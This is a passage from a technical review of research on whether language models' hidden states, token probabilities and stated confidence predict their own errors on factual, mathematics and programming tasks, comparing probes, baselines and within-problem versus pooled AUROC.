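On facts, the self-probe almost always outperforms the other model's probe. Ashuach and colleagues summarise its advantage as about 5%, which is the share of the other probe's distance from a perfect score that the self-probe closes, (self − other)/(1 − other). The gain in AUROC is smaller, at 0.015 to 0.034 wherever it is clearly above zero. For Gemma on TriviaQA, a gain of 0.034 that closes 6.8% of the distance implies AUROCs of about 0.50 for the other model's probe and 0.53 for the self-probe. So a model's hidden states contain private information about facts, but on disputed questions it makes the probe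 only slightly better than guessing. Most of what a probe detects on the full factual sets is public too, which fits the earlier finding that visits to a subject's Wikipedia page predict many errors.

The self-probe's advantage on facts may partly reflect a handicap in the other model's probe, which has learned to rely partly on that model's own private signal. That signal points the wrong way on every disputed question. The test therefore favours the self-probe, which makes its failure to win on MATH more convincing. With 2,500 to 3,000 disputed MATH problems for each pair of the smaller models, an advantage as large as the one on facts would probably have shown up.

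GSM1K gives weaker evidence because each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems, so each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.04 or 0.05. The self-probe had no advantage there either, and at the best layers its AUROC was 0.09 to 0.145 lower for the three smaller models.

The results for individual layers fit the idea that private information about facts comes from recall. On facts, the self-probe advantage is about zero in early layers, becomes reliably positive somewhere around layers 10 to 15 (a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the model), and grows in later layers. On MATH it stays near zero throughout, and on GSM1K it is mostly negative. More flexible, nonlinear probes showed the same contrast between facts and mathematics.

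### What names and nouns reveal

Ashuach and colleagues also tested how much of the signal depends on what a question is about. They kept only the names and nouns from each question and gave them to the model in a sentence of the form "This text discusses [A], [B], and [C]." They then used new probes to predict from this sentence whether the model would answer the original question correctly.

The probe kept about three-quarters of its margin over guessing when given the stripped text from MATH (75.6%), TriviaQA (75.0%) and HotpotQA (73.5%), and 53.7% on Mintaka. If the full question gives an AUROC of 0.80, keeping three-quarters of the margin over 0.5 means an AUROC of 0.725. Words such as "eigenvalue" and "asymptote" reveal the topic and level of a MATH problem, and that seems to be enough for most of the prediction. A stripped problem contains no question to solve, so these probes cannot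 be detecting how a derivation will go.

On GSM1K, the AUROC fell to about 0.49, which is roughly chance. A phrase like "savings account" doesn't indicate how many steps a word problem needs. Probes on the full questions work, so they must use how the quantities relate to each other. Those relationships are also a property of the problem, and other models represent them at least as well.

This experiment cannot separate public from private content, because the researchers read only the model whose success they were predicting. A name's familiarity to that model could be private. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports a related result: on tests in which models describe their own behaviour or decisions, a linear probe on the input embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens before any layer has run) did as well as the models themselves.

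### Twenty models judge what they can solve

Stated confidence allows a similar test on closed models. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks, and separately had them answer it. The benchmarks cover general knowledge (SQuAD with its source passages removed), exam questions, contract law, two levels of competition mathematics, and scientific programming.

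The study examined whether the models rate questions on one common scale. Suppose one model lists questions A, B, C and D as ones it can answer, and another lists only A and B. Only the first model lists C and D, so the two could be using the same scale with different thresholds. If one model instead listed only A and C and the other only B and D, one scale could not explain their answers.

Moran and Whiting used factor analysis to quantify this idea. For every pair of models, they estimated how strongly the scales underlying the yes/no answers correlate, allowing for different thresholds. One common scale could account for 55% of the variation on general knowledge, 48% on exam questions and 36% on law. They conclude that, on these tasks, the models largely share one axis of difficulty and differ in how readily they say yes.

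The case for a single axis is strongest for exam questions. Still, a second scale accounted for 31% of the variation in law, almost as much as the first, and even in general knowledge it accounted for 29%. Moran and Whiting attribute some of this to models that give the same answer to nearly every question, which makes their scales hard to estimate. For competition mathematics from the MATH dataset, the first scale accounted for only 25% of the variation. But the mathematics and programming answers did not fit the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

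A more direct test is to compare two models on the same question and check whether the one with higher stated confidence is more likely to get it right. Moran and Whiting measured this with a rank correlation between the difference in confidence and the difference in performance, where zero means no relation. The average over pairs of models was 0.037 for general knowledge, 0.025 for olympiad problems and 0.072 for MATH. Outside MATH, even these small correlations disappeared when Moran and Whiting compared models of similar overall accuracy.

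On MATH, almost all of the effect came from pairs in which only one model was trained for reasoning. The median correlation for these pairs was 0.129. When both models were reasoning models, the correlation was not statistically significant. The reasoning models often tried to solve the problem when asked only whether they could, and based their answer on the attempt. Moran and Whiting detected these attempts with a simple rule based on equations, numbered steps and phrases such as "which gives".

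An attempt at the problem can give an operator a useful warning, but only after the model has done some of the work. It also provides little evidence about hidden states. A model may have private information about its chances of success that its yes/no answer doesn't reflect, as the small advantage Ashuach and colleagues found on factual questions suggests.

The average judgement of all the models predicted a model's success better than the model's own judgement in every comparison but one, which was a virtual tie. Moran and Whiting tested one representative model per benchmark (two for general knowledge), sampling its yes/no judgement 20 times and using the share of yes answers as the predictor. For GPT-4o on MATH, this share had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.74 for the average judgement of all the models. This doesn't prove that a model's own judgement adds nothing, because averaging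 over different models cancels some of their individual errors.

Moran and Whiting also trained a simple classifier on features of the question and of the text in which a model discusses its confidence, such as hedging words, self-corrections and length. Its AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.77 on the benchmark it was trained on. When it was trained on one of the two sets of mathematics problems and tested on the other, its AUROC was 0.64 in one direction and 0.68 in the other, but it did no better than chance when transferred between recall and computation. This is consistent with the view that each kind of task has its own signal, though the classifier used text features rather than hidden states.

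### Evidence that each model has its own hard problems

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026). The researchers distinguished between problems that are hard for people and problems that are hard for a particular model, since a probe might detect either. They used about 4,000 problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition, which have difficulty ratings based on students' results. They also measured how often each language model solved the same problems over repeated attempts.

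They then trained separate probes to predict the two quantities from the hidden state just before the model begins to answer. They scored the probes with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. As a baseline, they trained a classifier on word frequencies, with more weight on words that appear in few problems.

| | Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | GPT-OSS-20B, medium | GPT-OSS-20B, high |
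|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, word frequencies | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model success, probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model success, word frequencies | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

GPT-OSS-20B is an open OpenAI model with three settings for how long it reasons. At every setting, a probe trained on the model's own results predicted the model's failures better than the students' difficulty ratings did. The model also wrote longer answers to problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that hidden states encode how hard a problem is for the model as well as how hard it is for people.

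The lower correlations for model success may partly reflect noisy measurements. GPT-OSS had only five attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time will succeed on all five attempts 59% of the time, and the problem then looks as easy as one it never gets wrong. Student ratings have no such ceiling. This ceiling effect gets worse as the model improves, so it could also explain part of the decline from 0.58 to 0.40.

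The method also works on code. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems graded by running tests, Lugoloobi and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts passed. The table gives AUROCs for three of the models.

| Model | Problems solved | Probe | Word frequencies | Question length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 3B | 14% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 15% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
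| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 30% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The questions themselves explain much of the high scores. Word frequencies predict success nearly as well as the probe for the two Coder models, and better than the probe for the DeepSeek model. A model that solves only 14% of the problems presumably solves the easy ones, and the wording of programming problems may show which are easy. For GPT-OSS, which solves 77% to 79%, the probe's AUROC is only 0.67 to 0.71.

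Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, obtained a similar result with Qwen3-4B on 444 LiveCodeBench tasks. The probe scored 0.88, and removing the part of each hidden state that varies linearly with prompt length lowered this to 0.84. Prompt length alone scored 0.66. However, the tasks range from easy to hard, and the study has no baseline from word frequencies or another model.

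Neither study of code tested a second model's hidden states, and neither did Lugoloobi and colleagues for mathematics. Beating a baseline based on word counts shows that representing the question's meaning helps, but not that the representation has to come from the model that will answer. Varshney and colleagues found a comparable margin using other models' hidden states, which gave an average AUROC of 0.86 on their group of 11 models, compared with 0.80 for the best method based on text embeddings.

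*Auditing the Judge* (2026) rules out one simple version of the difficulty explanation, that the probe only detects a problem's official difficulty level. It groups MATH problems by the dataset's five difficulty levels and tests the probe on three models at each level. In all 15 combinations of model and level, the probe beats a judge that scores by the probability of a "yes", and the probe's AUROC is nearly the same at every level. But problems within a level still differ in difficulty, and another model might detect those differences too.

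### What longer reasoning does to the signal

GPT-OSS solves more problems when it reasons for longer, but its failures become harder to predict. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the probe's average AUROC on mathematics fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high. They counted a problem as solved if the most common of five answers was correct. The average covers MATH, GSM8K and the 30-problem AIME 2025 competition, and the results on the individual benchmarks look quite different.

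| AUROC | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three sets | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| MATH | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| GSM8K | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| AMC (not in the average) | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| AMC, word frequencies | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

About four-fifths of the fall in the average comes from AIME. At high effort, GPT-OSS solved 28 of the 30 AIME problems, so the 0.38 figure is based on two failures. On MATH, with 5,000 test problems, the probe did not get worse.

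The same two failures undermine another inference by Lugoloobi and colleagues, that the information is still present at high effort in a form that linear probes miss. They base this on a nonlinear probe that averaged 0.76, but that probe scored 0.86 on AIME and did worse than the linear probe on both MATH and GSM8K.

The decline on AMC is better supported because the test has 2,975 problems. Word frequencies also became less predictive there, dropping by 0.07 while the probe dropped by 0.10. Much of the decline may therefore come from a change in which problems the model fails. Longer reasoning lets the model solve many problems that look hard, and the remaining failures may depend more on random mistakes than on anything visible in the question.

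*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) proposes a different explanation for why probes are weaker at larger reasoning budgets. Early probes detect information about the problem, and in this account that information fades as the model writes. Such fading cannot explain the AMC result, because Lugoloobi and colleagues read the hidden state before the model had written anything.

### Can both findings hold?

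The two main results can both be true, though they seem to conflict. One team finds that difficulty is specific to each model, and the other finds no private knowledge about mathematics. The first result concerns which problems a model fails, while the second concerns where researchers can find signals that predict those failures.

Suppose a model solves 90% of algebra problems and 40% of geometry problems, while students do the reverse. The students' difficulty ratings would predict the model's failures badly. But any model can tell geometry from algebra, so a probe on a second model, trained on the first model's results, would learn that the first model fails more often at geometry. It would predict those failures as well as a probe on the first model itself. So even when difficulty is specific to one model, other models can have the information needed to predict it.

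The results of Ashuach and colleagues show some sign of this. Their figures for Gemma on disputed MATH problems imply AUROCs of about 0.66 for the self-probe and 0.67 for the best probe on another model. Both probes could partly predict which disputed problems Gemma would solve, which should not be possible from overall difficulty alone. For Llama, the same calculation gives about 0.4 for both, so the probes ranked its disputed problems somewhat worse than chance. On present evidence, the most likely reading is that models have their own strengths and weaknesses in mathematics, and that other models can represent the problem features these depend on.

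A joint test would use the AMC problems, which have human ratings, and the LiveCodeBench problems, since Ashuach and colleagues did not test code. Three comparable models, A, B and C, would attempt each problem perhaps 50 times to give reliable success rates. Researchers would select the problems where A's and B's success rates differ most and try to predict which of the two does better. They would train one probe on A's hidden states, one on B's, one on both together and one on C's. The probe on C avoids the handicap in the earlier test, because selecting problems where A and B differ does not in itself make C's chance of success misleading. Word frequencies and human ratings would serve as baselines.

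If C's hidden states predict the winner as well as A's and B's do together, the information is public, even if A and B fail on very different problems. If A's and B's hidden states predict it clearly better, they contain private information about the models' reasoning that earlier tests missed. The same test should be run on factual questions, where self-probes have a known advantage. If it doesn't detect that advantage, it is too weak to support conclusions about mathematics.

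Such a test would still cover only what a model represents at the end of the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) instead examined hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, in a small model that runs its layers several times per token. Across 1,164 logic questions, simple features of the question combined with token probabilities predicted success about as well as the hidden states did. But when the model had given one right and one wrong answer to the same question, a probe of the hidden states ranked the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. Question difficulty cannot explain this result, since it was the same for both answers. A separate language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, which suggests that much of the evidence of error was already visible in the text.

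## Does it matter when the signal is read?

A model lacks a fact before it starts writing, but it can make a mistake partway through a derivation that began correctly. The two direct tests of whether a fact signal works on mathematics measured it at different times. Obeso and colleagues read hidden states while the model wrote its solution, and their entity probe worked. Cencerrado and colleagues read them before the model wrote anything, and their trivia direction failed. Timing is the most obvious explanation for the different results, though the tests also differ in other ways.

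### The two direct tests side by side

| | Entity probe on MATH, Obeso and colleagues | Trivia direction on GSM8K, Cencerrado and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Moment of reading | every token of the solution | last token of the question |
| Training data | about 25,000 answers with made-up names, dates, quantities and citations marked | up to about 48,500 trivia questions, each marked right or wrong |
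| Written working | yes | no |
| Score | highest token score in the solution | position along the direction |
| Layer read in Llama 3.3 70B | 76 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Test problems | 500 from competitions | about 8,000 school word problems |
| AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| AUROC, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.86 | 0.50 |

Both studies include Llama 3.3 70B, and both teams read the signal from the same layer, or one layer apart if they number layers differently. So neither the model nor the layer explains why one test gave 0.86 and the other 0.50.

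The prompts confirm that the GSM8K models did the arithmetic mentally, without writing out their working. Cencerrado and colleagues asked for a boxed integer and showed three solved examples, each with only a number as the answer. In one, Julie has read 12 pages of a 120-page book, then twice as many, and wants to read half of the remaining pages, and the answer given is just 42. A model that copies this format has to do every step before it writes the first digit, which explains why the six models solved only 11% to 44% of the problems.

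On MATH, the models wrote full solutions. In an example from Obeso and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B is asked for the smallest cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. It writes that 8 = 3 + 4 + 1 and answers 8, although 3, 4 and 1 are not consecutive. The right answer is 27, or 8 + 9 + 10. The mistake is already in the text when a probe reads the end of the solution, but not when it reads the end of the question.

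Researchers could test whether timing matters by applying both probes to the same MATH problems, once on the question and once on the written solution. If timing explains the results, both probes should do well on the solutions and badly on the questions. If the training data explain them, the entity probe should do better at both moments. Because the entity probe has only been fitted to answer tokens, researchers would also need to retrain a probe on question tokens to measure how much signal is present there.

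The other differences need separate tests. Asking the same questions with and without working, and reading the last question token each time, would isolate the effect of the working. To test the effect of the training labels, researchers could use the probes that Obeso and colleagues trained on trivia alone, which they tested only on trivia and long factual answers. Running one on MATH solutions would show whether training on the wrong quantities and claims in the long answers explains the difference. The scoring rule is the easiest to check, since the existing token scores could be averaged, or read only at the last token. Finally, researchers could swap the two problem sets, because MATH problems span five official levels of difficulty, so a probe that detects only difficulty has more variation to detect there than on GSM8K.

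Changing when the signal is read is probably not enough to make it carry over to reasoning, since the general-knowledge probes of Azizian and colleagues transferred poorly to word problems even when applied at the end of the answer.

Cencerrado and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable next token, so in their test the question alone determined each outcome. In that sense the information about failure existed before the answer, but when the signal is read still matters, because the information may not be easy to read that early. Predicting that a derivation will fail on its fifth line may take as much computation as writing the five lines, which is more than a linear probe can do.

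### Intermediate answers in long reasoning

Reasoning models often reach an answer, doubt it and try again, so researchers can read the signal several times within one solution. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) probed six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They split each solution wherever the model wrote something like "wait" or "alternatively", then used another language model to extract the answer from each part and mark it right or wrong. If a model calculates that Natalia sold 74 clips, writes "wait", recalculates and gets the correct answer, 72, the first part is marked wrong and the second right.

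The probe reads the last layer at the last token of each part. It could be a small neural network, but the team's selection procedure produced a linear probe in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. Each probe was trained on at most 1,000 problems. Three of the datasets contain math problems (GSM8K, MATH and AIME), and the fourth, KnowLogic, contains multiple-choice logic questions.

Zhang and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.7 throughout, though their table gives 0.67 for an 8-billion-parameter model on logic. AUROCs were higher on mathematics than on logic, and generally higher for larger models. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model exceeded 0.9 on AIME, but that figure comes from 104 intermediate answers to only 25 problems.

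Calibration was also good on the whole. Expected calibration error was between 0.01 and 0.05 on GSM8K, but it reached 0.13 or 0.14 in three other cases, although the paper summarizes it as staying below 0.1. A signal can be weak even when its calibration error is low. On logic, the 8B model's probe had a calibration error of only 0.07, but its Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1) was 0.23. A little under half of the answers were right, and using that fraction as the probability for every answer would have scored about 0.25.

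The next table shows how the 8B model's probe performed when trained on one dataset and tested on another. Each cell gives the AUROC, with the expected calibration error in brackets.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

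The probe trained on logic ranked mathematical answers better than it ranked logical ones. In the other five models, its AUROC on MATH was between 0.73 and 0.89. Zhang and colleagues describe transfer between logic and mathematics as unstable, and the reverse direction is indeed weak, but these figures suggest that the two share a good deal of signal. Logic answers may simply be harder to judge. (The in-domain results in the paper's tables for the other models repeat those of the 8B model, apparently by mistake, so they can't show how much those models lost in transfer.)

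Calibration transferred less well than ranking. The 8B model got 35% of its intermediate answers right on the AIME training problems, compared with 71% on GSM8K and 77% on MATH, so a probe trained on the easier problems overestimates the chance that an intermediate answer on AIME is right.

### Before and after an intermediate answer

Zhang and colleagues also read the 8B model's hidden states partway through each part of its MATH solutions, and trained probes to predict whether the coming answer would be right. Accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through, 69% at the halfway point, 74% just before the end and 79% at the answer itself. Most of the improvement came in the first and last tenths. These accuracies are modest, since always predicting "right" would score at least 70%, but the increase shows that information about the answer builds up as the model writes.

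They then used the probe to stop the model early on MATH. Without early stopping, the model solved 88.6% of the problems. When it stopped at the first answer that the probe gave a probability above 0.9, it solved the same share with 19% fewer tokens. With a threshold of 0.85, it used 24% fewer tokens and solved 88.2%, about two fewer of the 500 test problems. At 0.8, accuracy was 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% for a rule that used a similar number of tokens but stopped every solution after a fixed number of answers.

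Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have information about correctness that they don't use. The savings support this, but a probe that detected only difficulty could also produce them. It would stop at the first answer on easy problems, where that answer is usually right, and let the model continue on hard ones. A fixed rule can't treat easy and hard problems differently. Detecting difficulty could also raise the AUROCs, because they pool about seven intermediate answers per MATH problem across nearly 500 problems.

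This signal exists without training for long reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B had no such training, but the entity probe reached 0.85 with that model on MATH, and a probe in *Auditing the Judge* reached 0.86. The team suggests that models acquire the signal in training for long reasoning, because another probe on Llama 3.1 8B did much worse on MATH. That weaker result may instead come from reading only the last layer at a single token, or from having too few training examples.

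### Confidence over the course of a solution

In May 2026, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, asked how much a detector can learn without hidden states or text. At each token, they recorded one number,

c = −(1/20) Σ log P

where the sum runs over the 20 most probable next tokens. When one token is nearly certain, the other 19 have tiny probabilities and their negative logarithms are large, so a high c means high confidence. With only two candidates, probabilities of 50% and 50% would give 0.69, and 99% and 1% would give 2.31.

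A small neural network then took up to the last 2,048 of these numbers as input and predicted whether the final answer was right. The solutions came from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, which attempted 1,200 questions from each of three benchmarks, 128 times per question: GSM8K, MATH and the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU, a set of exam questions. No question appeared in both the training and test data. The main baseline was a fixed summary of the confidence near the end of the solution, and the network had a higher AUROC at every length tested, from 4 to 2,048 tokens.

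The network's AUROC also generally rose as it saw more of the solution. Some of that rise may be an effect of length, because a wide window can reveal how long a short solution is. A second test avoids this problem by using windows of only 64 tokens, and windows nearer the end generally predicted correctness better. The network therefore works best when the answer is close, as do the probes of Zhang and colleagues.

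Liu and colleagues also used the scores to choose between answers. For each question, they added up the scores of the solutions that gave the same answer and picked the answer with the highest total. This beat majority voting. A score that depended only on the question would give all 128 solutions equal weight, which is the same as a majority vote. So the improvement must come from differences between solutions to the same question, which difficulty can't explain. The test questions were new but came from the same benchmark, so these results do not show whether a network trained on mathematics would work on another kind of task.

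### Errors that another model can see

*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, also from May 2026, detects errors without using the solver's internal state. Its detector is a separate Qwen3 model with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which reads a finished solution and estimates the probability that each token is part of an error. Four language models marked the errors in about 49,000 training samples, and two stronger ones, GPT-5 and o3, marked those in the test solutions. The solver was GPT-4o-mini, whose hidden states outsiders can't read.

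On wrong solutions to MATH problems, the 8B detector had an F1 score of 65. F1 combines the share of flagged tokens that are wrong with the share of wrong tokens that are flagged, and 100 is perfect. The same Qwen model scored 49 when asked to point out the errors without this training, and the much larger reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 55. Of the four models that had marked the training data, only o4-mini scored higher than the detector, at 71. On correct solutions, the detector left 99% of tokens unflagged.

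Across four sets of competition problems, the detector's AUROC for distinguishing wrong tokens from right ones was 0.87 to 0.90. This figure uses only solutions that contain errors, so the detector can't score this well just by telling hard problems from easy ones. Token position could still raise the score, because tokens after a mistake are more likely to be wrong than those before it, and the paper reports no baseline for position.

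The detector was trained only on mathematics, but it also beat the untrained model on physics, graduate-level science and finance questions. It did worse on code, with F1 scores of 49 and 41 on two sets of programming problems. Adding code to the training data raised these to 74 and 70 without hurting performance on mathematics. Adding data helped much less when a different model wrote the solutions. On MATH solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash, the score was 41, and adding Gemini's own solutions and code to the training data raised it to 42.

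### Asking the model to check its own solution

*Auditing the Judge*, from November 2026, reads the signal later still. The model writes a solution, then receives the problem and the solution again and judges whether the answer is right. The baseline is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The probe reads 32 attention heads at the same moment, just before the verdict, so both scores come from the same computation. The table gives AUROCs for the baseline, for a probe trained on the same dataset and for one trained on the other dataset. The last column gives the AUROC for a simple classifier, also trained on the other dataset, that uses only seven surface features, such as the solution's length and number of digits.

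| Model and test set | Yes/no judgement | Probe, same dataset | Probe, other dataset | Surface features, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

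Within a dataset, the probe beat the judgement in five of six cases, and on MATH it did so at every official difficulty level. The advantage is clearest when an operator can review only a few answers. Reviewing the 5% of Gemma's GSM8K answers that the probe scored lowest would catch 49% of the errors, compared with 26% using the judgement. Half of Llama's MATH answers were wrong, so reviewing 5% of them could catch at most about 10% of the errors. The probe would catch 10% and the judgement 8%, and nearly every answer the probe flagged was wrong.

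The probe transferred less well than the results of Zhang and colleagues would suggest. Its AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.27 on the other dataset, and in five of six cases the probe did worse than the untrained yes/no judgement. The change of dataset may not be the only cause, because the MATH runs also used lower numerical precision and allowed longer replies.

Other results on MATH may partly reflect surface features. Counts of words, digits and symbols alone gave an AUROC of 0.77 for Llama 3.1 8B, not far below the entity probe's 0.85 with the same model. But these features don't account for everything a probe finds. After the researchers removed the part of the hidden states that varies linearly with the seven features, a probe trained on MATH still reached about 0.85 for Llama and 0.90 for Gemma.

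### A later fact signal or a signal of checking?

The fact signal may appear later in reasoning, which would explain all these results. On trivia it is readable when the question ends, while on a word problem it would become readable once the model has worked through the problem. The main evidence is that the entity probe, which was trained on factual answers, worked on solutions without retraining.

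The evidence is more consistent with a signal that reflects checking than with one that registers only a missing fact. Once a solution exists, a model can compare each line with the lines before it and with what it knows. It can do this even for a solution it didn't write, as the detector for GPT-4o-mini's errors shows. A signal that reflects checking should also get stronger closer to the answer, because there is more to compare, and it should carry over between kinds of reasoning, as it did from logic to mathematics. A signal that registers only a missing fact would not be expected to do any of these things.

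Models can also check facts. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* found that a probe of a model checking its own answers transferred well from logical inference to trivia, but poorly in the other direction. The entity probe may also be detecting the results of checking. It is applied to names and dates that are already written, and it was trained mostly on other models' text, so its training labels could not depend much on what its own model had failed to recall. The trivia direction is read before there is an answer to check, so it must depend on how well the model can recall the subject.

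If so, the two direct tests examined different signals. One tested a signal of recall, which did not carry over to mathematics, and the other tested a signal of checking, which did. Some uncertainty about reasoning would also be readable before the answer, but mostly as information about the problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues reached 0.85 on MATH before GPT-OSS had written anything, as high as the entity probe reached with access to the whole solution.

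This account predicts that the entity probe, with its weights unchanged, will detect wrong intermediate answers in the solutions that Zhang and colleagues collected, and will distinguish the 74 from the 72 in a single attempt at Natalia's problem. The trivia direction should fail at this even when read at the same tokens. If both probes succeed, then the simpler explanation, that the fact signal only needed more time, is right.

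## Can the signal tell a failing attempt from a hard task?

Two attempts at Natalia's problem, one ending in 74 and the other in 72, start from the same question, so a signal can distinguish them only by what happens during the attempts. Most published AUROCs don't test whether a signal can do this, because they pool attempts at many different problems. The test requires multiple attempts at each problem by the same model, and several teams collected or reused such data in 2026.

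### How pooling hides the difference

An AUROC, as in the earlier example with five answers, is an average over pairs of one failed and one successful attempt, with ties counting half. Suppose task u has F_u failed attempts and S_u successful ones. There are (ΣF_u)(ΣS_u) pairs in all, and ΣF_uS_u of them contain two attempts at the same task. The share of same-task pairs is therefore

w = ΣF_uS_u / (ΣF_u · ΣS_u)

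If A_within is the average over same-task pairs and A_cross the average over the rest, the average over all pairs is

A_pool = w·A_within + (1 − w)·A_cross

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* applies this formula to written reasoning, and *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents.

Suppose a model attempts an easy problem and a hard problem ten times each. It solves the easy one eight times and the hard one twice. Each attempt's score is its problem's failure rate, 0.2 for the easy problem and 0.8 for the hard one.

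| Failed attempt at | Successful attempt at | Pairs | Failed attempt's score is | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hard problem | easy problem | 8 × 8 = 64 | higher | 64 |
| easy problem | hard problem | 2 × 2 = 4 | lower | 0 |
| easy problem | easy problem | 2 × 8 = 16 | the same | 8 |
| hard problem | hard problem | 8 × 2 = 16 | the same | 8 |

The score gets 80 points from 100 pairs, so its pooled AUROC is 0.80. Its within-task AUROC is 0.50, because all 32 same-problem pairs are ties. With w = 0.32 and A_cross = 64/68 ≈ 0.94, the formula gives 0.32 × 0.50 + 0.68 × 0.94 ≈ 0.80.

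With more problems, w shrinks. If there are 250 problems of each kind, the same score still has a pooled AUROC of 0.80, but w is only 0.0013. Ranking the attempts at each problem perfectly, without changing the comparisons between problems, would raise the pooled AUROC by less than 0.001. With one attempt per problem, the pooled AUROC includes no same-problem comparisons, so w is zero. Both direct tests of whether a fact signal works on mathematics use one attempt per problem.

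Within-task AUROC uses only tasks with both successful and failed attempts, so it excludes tasks a model always solves or always fails. The result also depends on how tasks are weighted. With ten attempts per task, a task with five failures has 25 success-failure pairs and a task with one failure has 9, so an average over pairs can differ from an average over tasks.

### Repeated solutions to the same problem

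A score computed without looking at an attempt's reasoning can predict whether the attempt succeeds about as well as published probes do. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* takes 192,315 public solutions by DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model, and scores each one by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded. The AUROC was 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. Published probes of hidden states during reasoning have AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95. On 64 graduate-level science questions with 256 attempts each by Llama 3.3 70B, the same kind of score reached 0.917.

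The paper then rebuilds a published probe that predicts from a solution's first four tokens whether it will be correct. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote 256 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems. The rebuilt probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to the published 0.84. Only 22 problems had enough correct and incorrect solutions to compare attempts at the same problem, but they contained 94% of all failures. In that comparison the probe's AUROC was 0.496, with an interval from 0.466 to 0.527, and it stayed at chance at all ten positions tested, up to token 512. The problem's success rate alone, computed from the other 255 attempts, had a pooled AUROC of 0.981 on the set where the probe had 0.849. The probe therefore tracked difficulty less well than the success rate did, and at the positions tested it could not tell which attempts at the same problem would fail.

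A probe trained on attempts at many problems might miss a signal that exists within individual problems, so the paper subtracts each problem's average hidden state and trains a new probe on what remains. This probe was at chance at token 4, reached 0.556 at token 32 and stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. With a separate probe for each problem, most of the signal came from three of the 22 problems, which accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of the three, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model sometimes answered with hardly any reasoning. A probe can detect this from the first few tokens, but the common failures on hard problems had no such feature.

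A planned test on two smaller models also found no clear gain from early signals, but the evidence is weak because the test set had only 17 problems. Adding 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens to a description of the question raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85, and the interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to +0.17.

All these results concern early positions. The paper leaves open whether hidden states contain more information about the attempt at intermediate answers, where Zhang and colleagues read them. However, it predicts that Zhang and colleagues' AUROCs will fall substantially when computed within each problem.

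*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tracks a signal over whole solutions, using token probabilities rather than hidden states. Its best measure is the logit gap, the log probability of the most likely next token minus that of the twentieth most likely. The gap is 9.1 if the two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 0.01%, and 5.3 if they have probabilities of 40% and 0.2%. Five reasoning models answered questions from two years of the AIME competition and from a graduate science test, up to 256 times each, and the researchers averaged the gap over all the tokens in each response.

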